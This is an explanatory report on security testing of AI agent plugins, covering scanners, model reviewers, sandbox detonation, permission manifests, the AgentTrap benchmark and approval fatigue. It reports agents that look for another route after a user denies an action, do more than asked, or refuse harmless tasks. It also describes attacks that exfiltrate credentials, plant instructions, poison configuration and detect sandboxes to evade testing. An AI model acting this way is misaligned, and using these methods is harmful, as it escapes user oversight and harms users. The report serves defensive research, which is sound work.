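| Test | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern and code scanning | The plugin's files | Software searches for suspicious text and traces how the code handles data | A list of findings, usually with a severity and a location |
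| Review by a language model | The readable files and a prompt | A model judges whether the code and instructions look harmful | A verdict, often with reasons |
| Comparison of declared with actual behaviour | The description and permissions on one side, the code and instructions on the other | Software and a model turn both sides into lists of capabilities | The capabilities that appear on only one side |
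| Execution in a sandbox | The whole plugin and an agent to run it | The agent uses the plugin in isolation while other software monitors files, processes and network traffic | A record of actions and of any rules they broke |

A good test has a high detection rate, which is the share of malicious plugins it flags, and a low false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless plugins it flags by mistake. Most published measurements are for skills, so they are of little help in judging tests of MCP servers.

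### Pattern and code scanning

The simplest scanners search a plugin's files for text that matches a list of rules. A rule might match a command that downloads a script and passes it directly to the shell. Other scanners first parse the code into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, so their rules can match a function call however it is formatted.

Some scanners also use taint analysis. They mark data from a sensitive source, such as an environment variable that holds an access key, and follow it through the program. If the marked data reaches a network request, the scanner reports the path. Suppose a script reads a key on line 10, encodes it on line 40 and sends it on line 90. Each step is common in legitimate software, so a rule that checks one line at a time would either miss the theft or flag many harmless scripts.

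*MalSkillBench* compares detectors on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Snyk Agent Scan detected 28.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 82 harmless ones (about 2%). VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, detected 21.6% and wrongly flagged four. Both look for compact, explicit signs of an attack, which may be absent from a skill that presents the harmful step as a plausible prerequisite.

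Results also depend on the sample. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a 98.6% detection rate for Cisco's scanner on 622 malicious skills from ClawHub. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) tested one rule-based component of the scanner on 44 malicious skills from other registries, and it detected 39%. Testing only one component may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that most of the ClawHub skills use the same fake-prerequisite trick, which a few suitable rules can catch.

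Attackers can also disguise malicious skills so that many static scanners, which read a plugin's files without running them, no longer flag them.

### Review by a language model

A language model can assess instructions that no existing rule covers. The reviewer gives the model the skill's files and a prompt, and may use the prompt to list specific threats or to ask whether the instructions fit the skill's advertised purpose. If a skill for summarising documents includes an instruction to put the user's SSH keys in the summary, the model can flag it because a summary doesn't need them.

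*MalSkillBench* suggests that model-based detectors can be worse at finding attacks written in prose than attacks in code. Two such detectors, AI-Infra-Guard and the model-based version of Cisco's scanner, did well on theft carried out by code but worst on skills that manipulate the content an agent produces, finding 35.8% and 32.1% of these. An instruction that manipulates content can look like a legitimate one. For example, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a sentence that favours one company's product is an honest recommendation or a manipulation.

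Models and rules tend to miss different attacks, so a registry benefits from using both. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) simulated a registry that checks skills before admitting them. Three of the six attack types were structural, such as a missing signature or a file changed after signing, and three were semantic, such as a misleading description or hidden instructions to the agent's model.

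| Check | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 52.9% | 0% |
| Model only | 42.9% | 20% |
| Rules, then model | 7.9% | 20% |

If the two checks had made their mistakes independently, the combination would have admitted 0.529 × 0.429, or about 23%, of the malicious skills. The actual share was much lower because rules can verify a signature but can't judge the meaning of a description, which a model can. However, a registry with these error rates would reject 200 of every 1,000 legitimate submissions, so it would need an appeal process for developers.

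A model reviewer also has to read text that the attacker wrote, which may contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. The reviewer can also make mistakes without such manipulation. In one case from Wu and colleagues, the model judged a skill safe although the skill contained an encoded command that gave an outsider remote access. A fixed rule then overrode the model's verdict. The researchers kept the model version and prompts the same throughout their study, but they note that results can still vary between runs.

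### Comparing declared with actual behaviour

Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV) looks for differences between what a skill's publisher discloses and what the skill can do. Wu and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks, the parent company of Unit 42, divide a skill into metadata, code and instructions. They classify text by its content rather than by the file it is in, so an order such as "always invoke this skill" in the header of SKILL.md counts as an instruction.

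The researchers use a fixed vocabulary of 29 capabilities in seven groups: network, file system, process execution, environment, encoding, credentials and instruction-level threats. D is the set of capabilities that the metadata declares, and A is the set found in the code and instructions. The comparison produces two lists:

- A \ D contains the capabilities that are present but undeclared.
- D \ A contains the capabilities that are declared but absent.

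Suppose a weather skill's description mentions only network access, but its script also reads files and credentials. The declared capabilities are D = {network access}, and the actual capabilities are A = {network access, file reading, credential access}. A \ D contains file reading and credential access, and D \ A is empty. Undeclared capabilities matter more for security than declared but unused ones, because the user never agreed to them.

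BIV fills sets D and A in parallel. For D, a parser reads the structured fields and a language model reads the descriptions. For A, code analysers examine the scripts and a language model reads the instructions. The analysers also record chains of operations, such as reading an environment variable, encoding its value and sending it over the network. Such a chain can reveal an attack even when each step looks normal.

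The code analysis is strongest for Python, where it can follow data from one function to another. For JavaScript and shell scripts it matches patterns within a single file, so it can miss a key that one file reads and another sends. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes three filters that limit fabricated findings from the model. The first discards output that only repeats the vocabulary, the second requires a quoted passage for every claimed capability, and the third requires relevant keywords near any high-risk capability.

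The method assumes that the 29 capabilities cover all the relevant behaviour and that the code analysers reliably find the patterns they contain. It also assumes that the model and prompts stay fixed, since changing either could alter the sets.

#### Results for a whole registry

Wu and colleagues applied BIV to 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry in early 2026 and found 250,706 mismatches, of which 135,187 were undeclared capabilities. About 80% of the skills had at least one mismatch that the researchers could categorize. Blocking every skill with a mismatch would remove most of the registry's catalogue, so the researchers also tried to distinguish careless documentation from hostile intent.

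A set of 15 rules labelled 45.9% of the categorised mismatches, and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the rest after considering all of a skill's mismatches together. Together, they classified 81.1% as developer oversight and 18.9% as hostile intent. The oversight group includes 8,004 ambiguous cases, but excluding them changes the split by only one percentage point.

The hostile share varied greatly with the type of capability:

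| Undeclared capability | Share labelled hostile |
|---|---|
| Instruction-level threats | 96% |
| Credentials | 56% |
| Network | 37% |
| Process execution | 12% |
| File system | 10% |

Combinations of capabilities varied just as much in how often they were hostile. Downloading something and then executing it was hostile in 86% of cases, while reading one file and writing another was hostile in 8%. A registry should set a separate threshold for each capability or combination, because a single threshold would either block ordinary file tools or let credential theft through.

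The results suggest three levels of follow-up. A security reviewer would have to examine the 2,490 skills (5.0%) with multi-stage attack chains. Another 8,389 (16.8%) would need a review that considers their purpose, and 28,940 (57.9%) would only need the developer to correct the documentation. Unit 42 gives 72.5% for this last group in its own summary. Reviewers of the first group could start with two patterns: stealing data and sending it out, and hijacking the agent and then sending data out. At least one of these appears in 70.5% of the skills with attack chains.

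All these labels are predictions, since Wu and colleagues did not run the flagged skills to confirm an attack. They had people check 150 mismatches without seeing the tool's answers, but this tested only how well the tool extracted capabilities, not how well it labeled intent. The split between 81.1% oversight and 18.9% hostility is therefore much less certain than its precision suggests.

#### How well the comparison finds malicious skills

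The researchers turned BIV into a detector by giving its findings and the skill's files to a language model, and let fixed rules override the model for high-risk patterns. In a test on 906 skills, 404 of them malicious, this detector caught 93% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. Without BIV's findings, the same model caught 69% and wrongly flagged 0.6%.

Most of the malicious skills in this test were synthetic, generated by the researchers using published methods. Of the 44 real ones, the model alone found 14. BIV, which gives the model structured evidence, still found only 28 (64%).

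BIV also can't determine whether a disclosed capability is acceptable. A publisher could describe a malicious skill as a backup tool that reads private files and uploads them, and the declared and actual capabilities would match. The flow analysis doesn't record destinations, so it can't distinguish sending data to the skill's legitimate service from sending it to an attacker. The fixed rules may still flag a dangerous chain, but the registry would then be relying on attack patterns again.

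### What a formal analysis guarantees

Cisco's scanner documentation warns that "no findings does not mean no risk". In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) aims for a stronger claim: under certain assumptions, if his tool SkillFortify finds no violation, the skill can't exceed its declared permissions.

The analysis uses four levels of access, ordered NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN, and eight types of resource: file system, network, environment variables, shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and database. A capability pairs a resource with an access level, such as (network, READ). For each resource r, D(r) is the level the publisher declares, and I(r) is the level the tool infers from the skill's contents.

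The tool infers levels with simple rules. A web address requires at least READ access to the network, and a request type that can change data on a server, such as POST, requires WRITE. A shell command requires WRITE access to the shell. The tool reports a violation wherever I(r) > D(r). If a file converter declares only READ access to the file system but contains a POST request, then I(network) = WRITE and D(network) = NONE, which is a violation.

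The central theorem covers every possible run of a skill without violations. Whenever the skill accesses a resource r at some level ℓ, that level satisfies ℓ ≤ D(r). The proof combines two inequalities:

1. ℓ ≤ I(r), because the tool never infers less access than the skill actually uses.
2. I(r) ≤ D(r), because the tool found no violation.

The check itself establishes the second inequality, so only the first needs justification. For that, Bhardwaj uses abstract interpretation, a method of proving facts about programs by calculating with simplified values. One function, α, turns a set S of possible program states into the lowest access levels that cover them. Another, γ, turns a set of levels a into all the states that stay within them. The two must satisfy α(S) ≤ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a). If every inference rule respects this relationship, the tool may overestimate a skill's access but can't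 underestimate it.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- **Extraction:** The tool must have extracted the operation in question. If a script assembles a command from fragments at runtime, that command is outside the theorem.
- **Scope of the model:** The eight resources and the inference rules must cover the behaviour. A deceptive name, for example, isn't a form of access.
- **Fixed contents:** The theorem applies to code, configuration and metadata. It doesn't cover what a language model does after reading the instructions.
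- **Perfect sandbox:** A separate theorem about the strongest possible attacker assumes that nobody can escape from a correctly built sandbox without a capability that permits it. SkillFortify doesn't yet include a sandbox to enforce its limits at runtime.

The guarantee is also almost worthless if a skill declares shell access. Shell commands can read files, use the network and start other programs, so a user who grants this access gives the skill most of their own authority. The check also requires a declared set of permissions, which the standard SKILL.md header doesn't have to include.

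Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills and server configurations, 270 of them malicious. It detected 250 of the malicious ones (92.6%) and raised no false alarms. However, the harmless examples were designed to contain no suspicious behaviour, while real harmless plugins often run programs and use the network, so the false-positive rate could be higher in practice. Twelve of the 20 misses involved misleading names, including all eight cases in which a public skill used the name of a company's private one. A tool can't detect such a conflict from the skill's contents alone.

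Pattern matching alone found all 250, and the tool's information-flow rule added none. Bhardwaj reports this as a negative result and leaves open whether the method or the collection of test skills caused it. The theorem limits permissions, but the experiment doesn't show that it improves malware detection.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) deals more directly with the problem that a language model may act differently each time it reads the same skill text. It concerns the highest of four verification levels, which requires a machine-checkable proof that a skill's behaviour stays within its declared capabilities. Because the model's actions can vary, such a proof first needs a definition of "behaviour".

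### Running the plugin in a sandbox

Malicious behaviour in a skill often results from several parts working together. *MalSkills* gives the example of a prompt that tells the agent to collect information, a script that reads the files, and a configuration file that contains the attacker's address. A sandbox test runs all the parts together and records the effect.

SkillDetonate, developed by Ji and colleagues in Hong Kong, runs a skill with a working agent in an isolated Linux container. The team tested it with the open-source agent opencode and a DeepSeek model. SkillDetonate's verdict depends on what happens at the boundary with the operating system, not on the agent's opinion of the skill.

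A virtual file system handles every attempt to open a file. For a file that belongs to the skill, it returns the real contents. For a sensitive file outside the skill, such as an SSH key, it returns a unique marker like "#data7" in place of the secret. For anything else, it reports that the file doesn't exist.

SkillDetonate then follows the marker through the system. If a process reads marked data, every file it writes afterwards also counts as marked, even if the contents are compressed or encrypted. The tool records these connections with eBPF, a Linux feature for observing system calls. It can also follow data through the language model, because any output that contains the marker must come from the sensitive file.

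There are two rules for judging the recorded events. The confidentiality rule forbids sending marked data to an address that isn't on an approved list. The integrity rule forbids writing outside approved folders and installing or running programs from untrusted sources.

The confidentiality rule could have exposed the weather tool from ClawHavoc if the tester had listed OpenClaw's file of access keys as sensitive. The tool's script would have received a marker instead of the real keys, and sending that marker to the attacker would have broken the rule.

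A skill can also write new instructions for itself while it runs. When a new instruction file appears in the skill's folder, SkillDetonate passes it to the agent in the same session, so the test includes instructions that weren't in the original download.

#### Results and missed attacks

Ji and colleagues measured a 97% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate on synthetic attacks. They tested 150 malicious and 50 harmless skills, each in its original form and in two disguised forms. The false-positive rate is therefore based on three false alarms in 150 runs, a small sample for a claim about a large registry.

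The sandbox detected 87% of real malicious skills, and its rate stayed between 84% and 91% in all three forms. Cisco's scanner detected 98.6% of the original versions but only about 10% of the disguised ones. A registry that expects attackers to adapt has good reason to prefer the sandbox, even though the scanner did better on the originals.

The 87% detection rate covers only the 622 of 703 skills whose attacks the researchers could reproduce in a single Linux container. They consider the other 81 an engineering problem. The current system would still miss those attacks, and counting them lowers the detection rate to about 77%.

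The researchers also disabled parts of the system to see what each contributes. Without the markers, the average detection rate on the synthetic attacks hardly changed, but false positives rose from 2% to 16% because the tool could no longer check whether sensitive data had reached the network. Without the step that feeds new instructions back to the agent, the detection rate for skills that reveal their instructions in stages fell from 95% to 30%.

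In most of the real attacks that the sandbox missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to observe. A different model might have obeyed. Other missed attacks needed a server, an account or an access key that the test environment lacked, and a few exceeded the 15-minute time limit.

Attackers can also write skills that act harmlessly when they detect a test. This is an old problem in malware analysis, but an attacker can now simply instruct the agent to look for signs of a sandbox. Ji and colleagues suggest more realistic environments, repeated runs with different prompts, and an agent trained to follow every branch of the instructions. These measures would increase coverage, but tests could still miss some hidden actions.

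### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among the 98,380 they collected. Suppose a registry tested this collection with a detection rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 2%:

1. The test would flag 0.97 × 157 ≈ 152 malicious skills and miss five.
2. It would also flag 0.02 × 98,223 ≈ 1,964 of the remaining skills, if all of those were harmless.
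3. The total would be 2,116 alarms, of which 152, or about 7%, would be correct.

These rates come from different datasets, so the result is an illustration, not a forecast. The detection rate comes from synthetic attacks and the false-positive rate from the harmless skills in the same benchmark. The number of malicious skills comes from two public registries and is a minimum.

Using the 87% detection rate for real attacks barely changes the share of correct alarms, which falls to 6.5%. The false-positive rate affects this share far more. Three false alarms in 150 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 5.7%, even assuming that the different versions of each skill are independent. At 0.7%, about 18% of the alarms would be correct, and at 5.7%, fewer than 3%.

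The proportion of malicious skills matters just as much. In Koi's first audit of ClawHub, 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. The same test would have flagged about 331 of the malicious skills and 50 harmless ones, so 87% of the skills it flagged would have been malicious. Deleting every flagged skill might have worked well during ClawHavoc, but in the larger collection it would have removed nearly 2,000 harmless skills along with 152 malicious ones.

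Using the alarms to select skills for human review makes more sense. In the example, reviewers would look at 2,116 skills instead of 98,380. About one in 20,000 of the skills that passed would be malicious, compared with one in 627 before the test. That is a useful reduction in risk for the average skill, but less reassuring for a skill designed to pass this particular test.

A sandbox test is also slow. Ji and colleagues needed 153 seconds per skill, so the whole collection would take about 174 days in one container, or less than two days in 100 containers in parallel. Bhardwaj's static tool checked 540 examples in 0.3 seconds. A registry can save time by using a fast scanner to reject obvious malware first. It shouldn't skip the sandbox for everything the scanner passes, because a scanner with the detection rate of Snyk Agent Scan would miss more than 70% of the malicious skills.

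### The gap between review and use

Each of these tests examines a plugin at one moment, while the agent may use it for months. If the plugin tells the agent to read a web page, the author of that page can change the instructions after the review, as AIR did with its test skill in June 2026.

A sandbox can only test the page it receives during the run, so a longer or stricter review wouldn't have caught the later instructions, which didn't exist yet. Bhardwaj says his analysis can't detect attacks in content that a skill fetches after the inspection. The operator of a remote MCP server can also send harmless answers to the tester and different ones to customers.

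The agent can also change after the test. A new model may follow a malicious instruction that the tested model ignored, even if the skill stays the same. Test results should include the agent and model tested, the date, and the digest of the plugin's files, so that users can check whether the results still apply to their installation.

Each update needs the same tests, so Badhe and Tiwari's simulated registry treats it as a new submission. Ji and colleagues propose recording a skill's digest when it is scanned and checking that it still matches before each run. This would catch local changes between updates, but it would also stop skills that legitimately modify their own files.

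Requiring a matching digest for everything a plugin fetches would stop many plugins from working, because they exist to fetch new information. A search tool returns web pages that nobody has reviewed, so the host has to limit what the agent may do after reading them.

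## Deciding which actions a plugin may take

Testing can suggest that a plugin is harmless, but the agent host still needs a rule for whether to run each call, block it, or ask a person. Few hosts connect that rule to the test results. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, Claude Code applies the user's chosen permission mode and then a list of allow rules. Neither step depends on how carefully anyone examined the plugin.

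### What skills declare today

A permission manifest is the natural basis for such a rule. An Android app has to declare that it uses the camera, or the operating system refuses it access. By contrast, the experimental allowed-tools field in SKILL.md lists pre-approved tools, but in at least one major host, tools that aren't on the list stay available. The specification's example, which Willison quotes, includes Bash(git:*), an entry that pre-approves any git command.

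*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools, and 457 of those left out something their files could do. Earlier studies of Android apps and browser extensions found that developers made the opposite error and requested more permissions than they needed. The difference probably comes from enforcement. Leaving a tool out of the header doesn't stop a skill from using it, whereas an Android app can't use a permission it didn't request.

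Half of the skills showed signs of shell access, and 13% showed signs of access to credentials. A language model inferred these capabilities from the files, using an unpublished prompt. When the researchers ran the skills in a sandbox, only about one in twelve used a shell, but a single session exercises few of a skill's functions.

### A manifest with a verification level

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement. A skill counts as untrusted code until someone has verified it, regardless of who signed it, and the result determines how often the host must ask a person. Metere works for Enclawed, and the proposal builds on open-source software of the same name.

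The schema defines a skill as

Skill = (M, content, σ)

where M is the manifest, content is SKILL.md with its scripts and other files, and σ is a signature over both. The manifest has five required fields:

- a label for the skill's secrecy classification, which can't exceed the clearance of the signer or the user
- the capabilities that the skill intends to use
- the signer's key
- a version number that can only rise, as in TUF
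- the verification level

Capabilities come from a fixed vocabulary and usually name a target. For example, fs.read(path) allows reading under one folder, net.egress(host) allows contact with one server, and pay(token, amount) allows a payment. The vocabulary separates file changes that the host can undo from those it can't. A write is reversible if it goes through a buffer from which the host can restore the old state, but not if it goes directly to the disk. Sending an email is always irreversible.

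The verification level decides what happens to irreversible calls:

| Level | Basis | Call within the manifest | Call outside the manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNVERIFIED | Nobody has examined the skill | A person decides | A person decides |
| DECLARED | An authorised signer has read the skill and vouches for its capabilities | Runs automatically | Goes to the approver |
| TESTED | The skill has also passed an adversarial test | Runs automatically, and the host checks its log during the session | Goes to the approver |
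| FORMAL | A tool has proved that the skill stays within its capabilities | As for TESTED | As for TESTED |

The approver can be a person, a remote service or a policy file that the model can't reach. For every irreversible call, the host records the request, the decision and the outcome, and gives all three records the same number.

DECLARED already removes as many prompts as TESTED does, so a skill can delete files without a prompt once one signer has read it, provided its manifest lists the deletion.

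The host checks the manifest at startup, before it reads any outside input, and then fixes the level for the session so the agent can't raise it. A person must approve any edit the agent makes to a loaded skill, and the edited version counts as a new skill that needs verification before the next session. Otherwise, a verified skill could keep its privileges after an agent rewrote it. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) extends this idea to dependencies. Its system, ClosureBound, checks at the time of use whether the code and all its dependencies are the same as when someone granted permission.

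### Twelve calls with and without verification

Suppose a bookkeeping skill makes 12 irreversible calls to close the month. Its manifest covers nine of them: eight that each overwrite a file in the accounts folder and one that posts a summary to an internal channel. The manifest doesn't cover the other three, which pay two suppliers and email the tax adviser.

If the skill is unverified, the user gets 12 approval requests. At DECLARED or TESTED, the nine covered calls run automatically, so the user gets three. Metere's paper is inconsistent about these three calls. Its rules for each level send them to the approver, but its description of the vocabulary requires the host to deny any undeclared capability. If the host denied them, the user would get no requests, and the suppliers would not be paid until someone extended the manifest and verified the skill again.

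Suppose a script contains a line that replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the reviewer missed it. The manifest allows the script to write to files in the accounts folder, so it runs without a prompt. The manifest doesn't cover payments, so the user is still asked to approve the payment, but it appears to go to a familiar supplier. If the reviewer had also approved payments in the manifest, the money would be sent without asking the user.

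A wrongly verified plugin can therefore do as much damage as its manifest allows, which is a good reason to keep manifests narrow. It can do this in every session until someone withdraws the verification, whereas a user who clicks carelessly approves only one call.

### Checking the log against the world

Metere's correctness criterion asks whether the log of approved actions matches what changed. Let s₀ and s₁ be the states, before and after a run, of everything the agent is able to change, and let L be the log. Then:

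D = delta(s₀, s₁)

S = { r ∈ L : r.type = irreversible.executed and r.ok = true }

D contains the observed changes, and S contains the log entries for irreversible actions that the host approved and completed. If π reduces each item to its operation and target, the run passes exactly when

π(D) = π(S)

with repeated items counted separately. Every change must have a matching entry, and every entry must have a matching change. If nine files in the accounts folder have changed but the log contains eight overwrites, something bypassed the approval step. The comparison also exposes invented log entries, calls that failed although the log records success, and actions that hit the wrong target.

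The altered bank details would pass, because the operation and the file are both correct and π discards the content. The criterion also misses a skill that reads a secret and sends it out through a channel the host doesn't monitor. If another program changes the same files during the run, the host can't tell which program made which change. The definition also has a gap, because S contains only irreversible actions. When the host commits a reversible write, a file changes, and a literal implementation would wrongly report a fault.

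The enclawed software implements the signed loading, the approval step, the log and the buffer. The comparison raised no false alarm in 5,400 simulated runs without faults, and it caught the fault in all 21,600 runs that contained one of the four faults described above. This confirms that the code follows the definition, but Metere injected exactly the faults that the definition rules out. In a second experiment, ten families of language models produced 4,816 hostile messages and a similar number of legitimate ones. The open-source version stopped 76.3% of the hostile messages and raised no false alarm. According to Metere, the missed messages were ones in which the model had failed to produce a real attack.

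The FORMAL level is still an aspiration, and the rules for adopting the scheme in other hosts are a proposal. The test for the TESTED level is also weaker than the name suggests. The operator runs the skill alongside agents instructed to destroy files, and the skill passes if D and S match in every round. A skill that steals only through actions in its manifest would also pass, since the log would record each theft correctly.

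### AgentTrap: leaving the decision to the model

A host could do without these mechanisms if the model noticed unsafe instructions by itself. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing et al., 2026) tests whether it does. The attacker controls a third-party skill, including its instructions, scripts, templates and settings, but not the user's request, the model or the host. The user installs the skill and asks for something ordinary, such as a status email. The threat model also includes the agent's environment, because memory, stored logins and sandbox rules can determine whether an attack works.

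The benchmark has 91 malicious and 50 harmless tasks. Ten of the malicious skills come from ClawHub. The researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills, and spread them over 16 types of impact:

| Impact | What the skill attempts |
|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Collect files or credentials and send them out |
| System integrity | Change startup files, services or local settings |
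| Prompt injection | Hide instructions in content that the model reads |
| Configuration poisoning | Write settings that later sessions will trust |
| Resource abuse | Waste computing time, storage or model usage |
| Content-safety bypass | Get unsafe content or detector evasion under a harmless pretext |
| Output tampering | Slip affiliate links or hidden edits into results |
| Unauthorised disclosure | Add hidden recipients to messages |
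| Code injection | Make the agent run the attacker's code |
| Disinformation | Present invented data or citations as real |
| Cross-skill collusion | Split an attack between components |
| Steganographic payload | Hide the attack in invisible text, encodings or metadata |
| Supply-chain attack | Install malicious dependencies |
| MCP abuse | Redirect or over-authorise tool connections |
| Privilege escalation | Obtain higher permissions or private keys |
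| Autonomous enrolment | Register the agent with an outside command system |

In one task, a template for the status email adds a hidden BCC recipient. In another, the script that packages a new skill also writes an AGENTS.md file, which can influence later sessions.

The researchers tested eight models with a minimal set of tools, and six of them also in a full agent host. All actions ran in the same sandbox, with fake credentials and fake network destinations. The researchers decided in advance what would count as evidence of success for each task, and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge cases that depended on meaning. The table counts outcomes for the malicious tasks. A block means the agent reached the attack and explicitly refused or neutralised it.

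| Model | Host | Attack succeeded | Blocked | No attack observed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Minimal | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
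| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| Tencent HY3 Preview | Minimal | 48 | 1 | 30 | 12 |
| Tencent HY3 Preview | OpenClaw | 37 | 1 | 43 | 19 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal | 73 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenClaw | 44 | 5 | 35 | 16 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Minimal | 58 | 1 | 32 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

The OpenClaw rows are poor evidence. Each row adds up to 100 outcomes although there were only 91 malicious tasks, and the researchers warn that these runs were unstable.

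A low number of successful attacks can mean that the agent never got far enough to be attacked. Claude Haiku had 56 inconclusive runs in the minimal setup, so it may be less safe than it looks there. In Claude Code, 72 attacks on it succeeded. Sonnet blocked many more attacks in Claude Code than in the minimal setup, but it also fell for more. Among runs that ended in either a successful attack or an explicit block, it blocked 64% in the minimal setup and 63% in Claude Code, so Claude Code seems to have exposed it to more attacks without making it better at recognising them. Sonnet in the minimal setup was the only agent to refuse harmless tasks, rejecting five of the 50.

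The agents did best against prompt injection, hidden payloads and attempts to bypass content rules, which tend to look like tricks. They did worst against configuration poisoning, MCP abuse and attacks on system integrity, where the harmful step looks like ordinary setup work. ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites exploited the same weakness in people, who mistook them for normal setup steps.

When Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini review the skill files before installation, it flagged 80 of the 91 malicious skills and two of the 50 harmless ones. As the working agent, the same model explicitly blocked none of the attacks in the minimal setup and two in Codex CLI. The reviewer's prompt drew on known attacks, which may have helped it on this benchmark. Still, a model can evidently carry out attacks while working on a user's task even if it can recognise many of them when asked to look.

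The researchers also gave Sonnet in Claude Code standing instructions from an imaginary developer who hates confirmations and security advice. Blocks fell from 56 to 52, which they consider a material change. But successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31, so the evidence that the instructions had an effect is weak.

Even the best defender in the table let more than a third of the attacks through when it ran in a full host, so a host that relies on the working model to notice attacks has no dependable control over its plugins. The models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The mix of attacks was also chosen deliberately and doesn't reflect how common each type is in registries.

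### Permissions that are too broad

Shell access undermines a manifest just as it undermines Bhardwaj's guarantee. Even a sensible permission can be too broad for the task. For example, a skill may need to send mail for one request but not for the next. *SkillScope* (2026) calls this task-conditioned over-privilege and therefore derives the permitted actions from both the task and the skill.

The case for broad permissions is that agents have to improvise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way when a user denies a request. This is often useful, for instance when the agent can finish without a sensitive file it asked to read. It is a problem when the user objected to the action itself, not just to one way of doing it. Participants had also seen agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. Narrowing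 a plugin's manifest only partly solves that problem.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of enforcing a manifest. The system denies everything that nobody has authorised. For sensitive actions, the user can approve once, approve for the session or refuse. Before a shell command runs, a small agent works out which permissions the command and its scripts need. Across three hosts, the success rate of obvious injected instructions fell from 36.7% to 18.0%, and that of instructions blended into the skill's context fell from 35.3% to 20.7%. This is a reduction of nearly half, but about one attack in five still succeeded. Harmless tasks mostly still worked, with about 25% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

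### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But testers in the same study blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the company blog Hyrax. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

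Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers more careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others. The sample isn't representative, and the survey can't establish why. Perhaps the people who use agents most have both heard of more incidents and approved more prompts without reading them closely.

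Critics of constant prompting offer several replacements. Metere proposes verification, which would have cut the prompts in the bookkeeping example from 12 to three. The wrongly verified skill would then skip the prompt at the altered file, but if users catch bad calls at the testers' rate, that prompt would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of stopping it. Another option is to let actions run automatically inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts with this method, but warns that it works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

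Anthropic went further in August 2026 and made automated review the default for several Claude Code plans. A separate model, called the classifier, decides which actions may proceed. According to Hyrax, it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its block rate didn't decline during long sessions. These are the vendor's own measurements of a feature that also makes its product more convenient. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, cautioned that the classifier could allow risky actions if the user's intent was unclear, and it recommended isolated environments.

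Claude Code also has a setting that skips all permission prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as unsafe in most situations. Metere would forbid hosts from offering such a setting. A user who turns it on removes approval even for plugins that nobody has examined. The argument for offering one is that people who face hundreds of prompts will find a way around them.

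Users could also set standing rules for what a plugin may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group had to approve each action, a second had a model screen them, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

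The group with rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group asked to approve every action and 54% for the group with model screening. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Participants in all three groups still felt highly in control. The experiment put no real money or data at stake, and Yan assigned the last recruits only to the rules group. The difference between the rules and model screening groups was also no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

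### Consent that users don't understand

Many approval prompts show a command without its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. One example is a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

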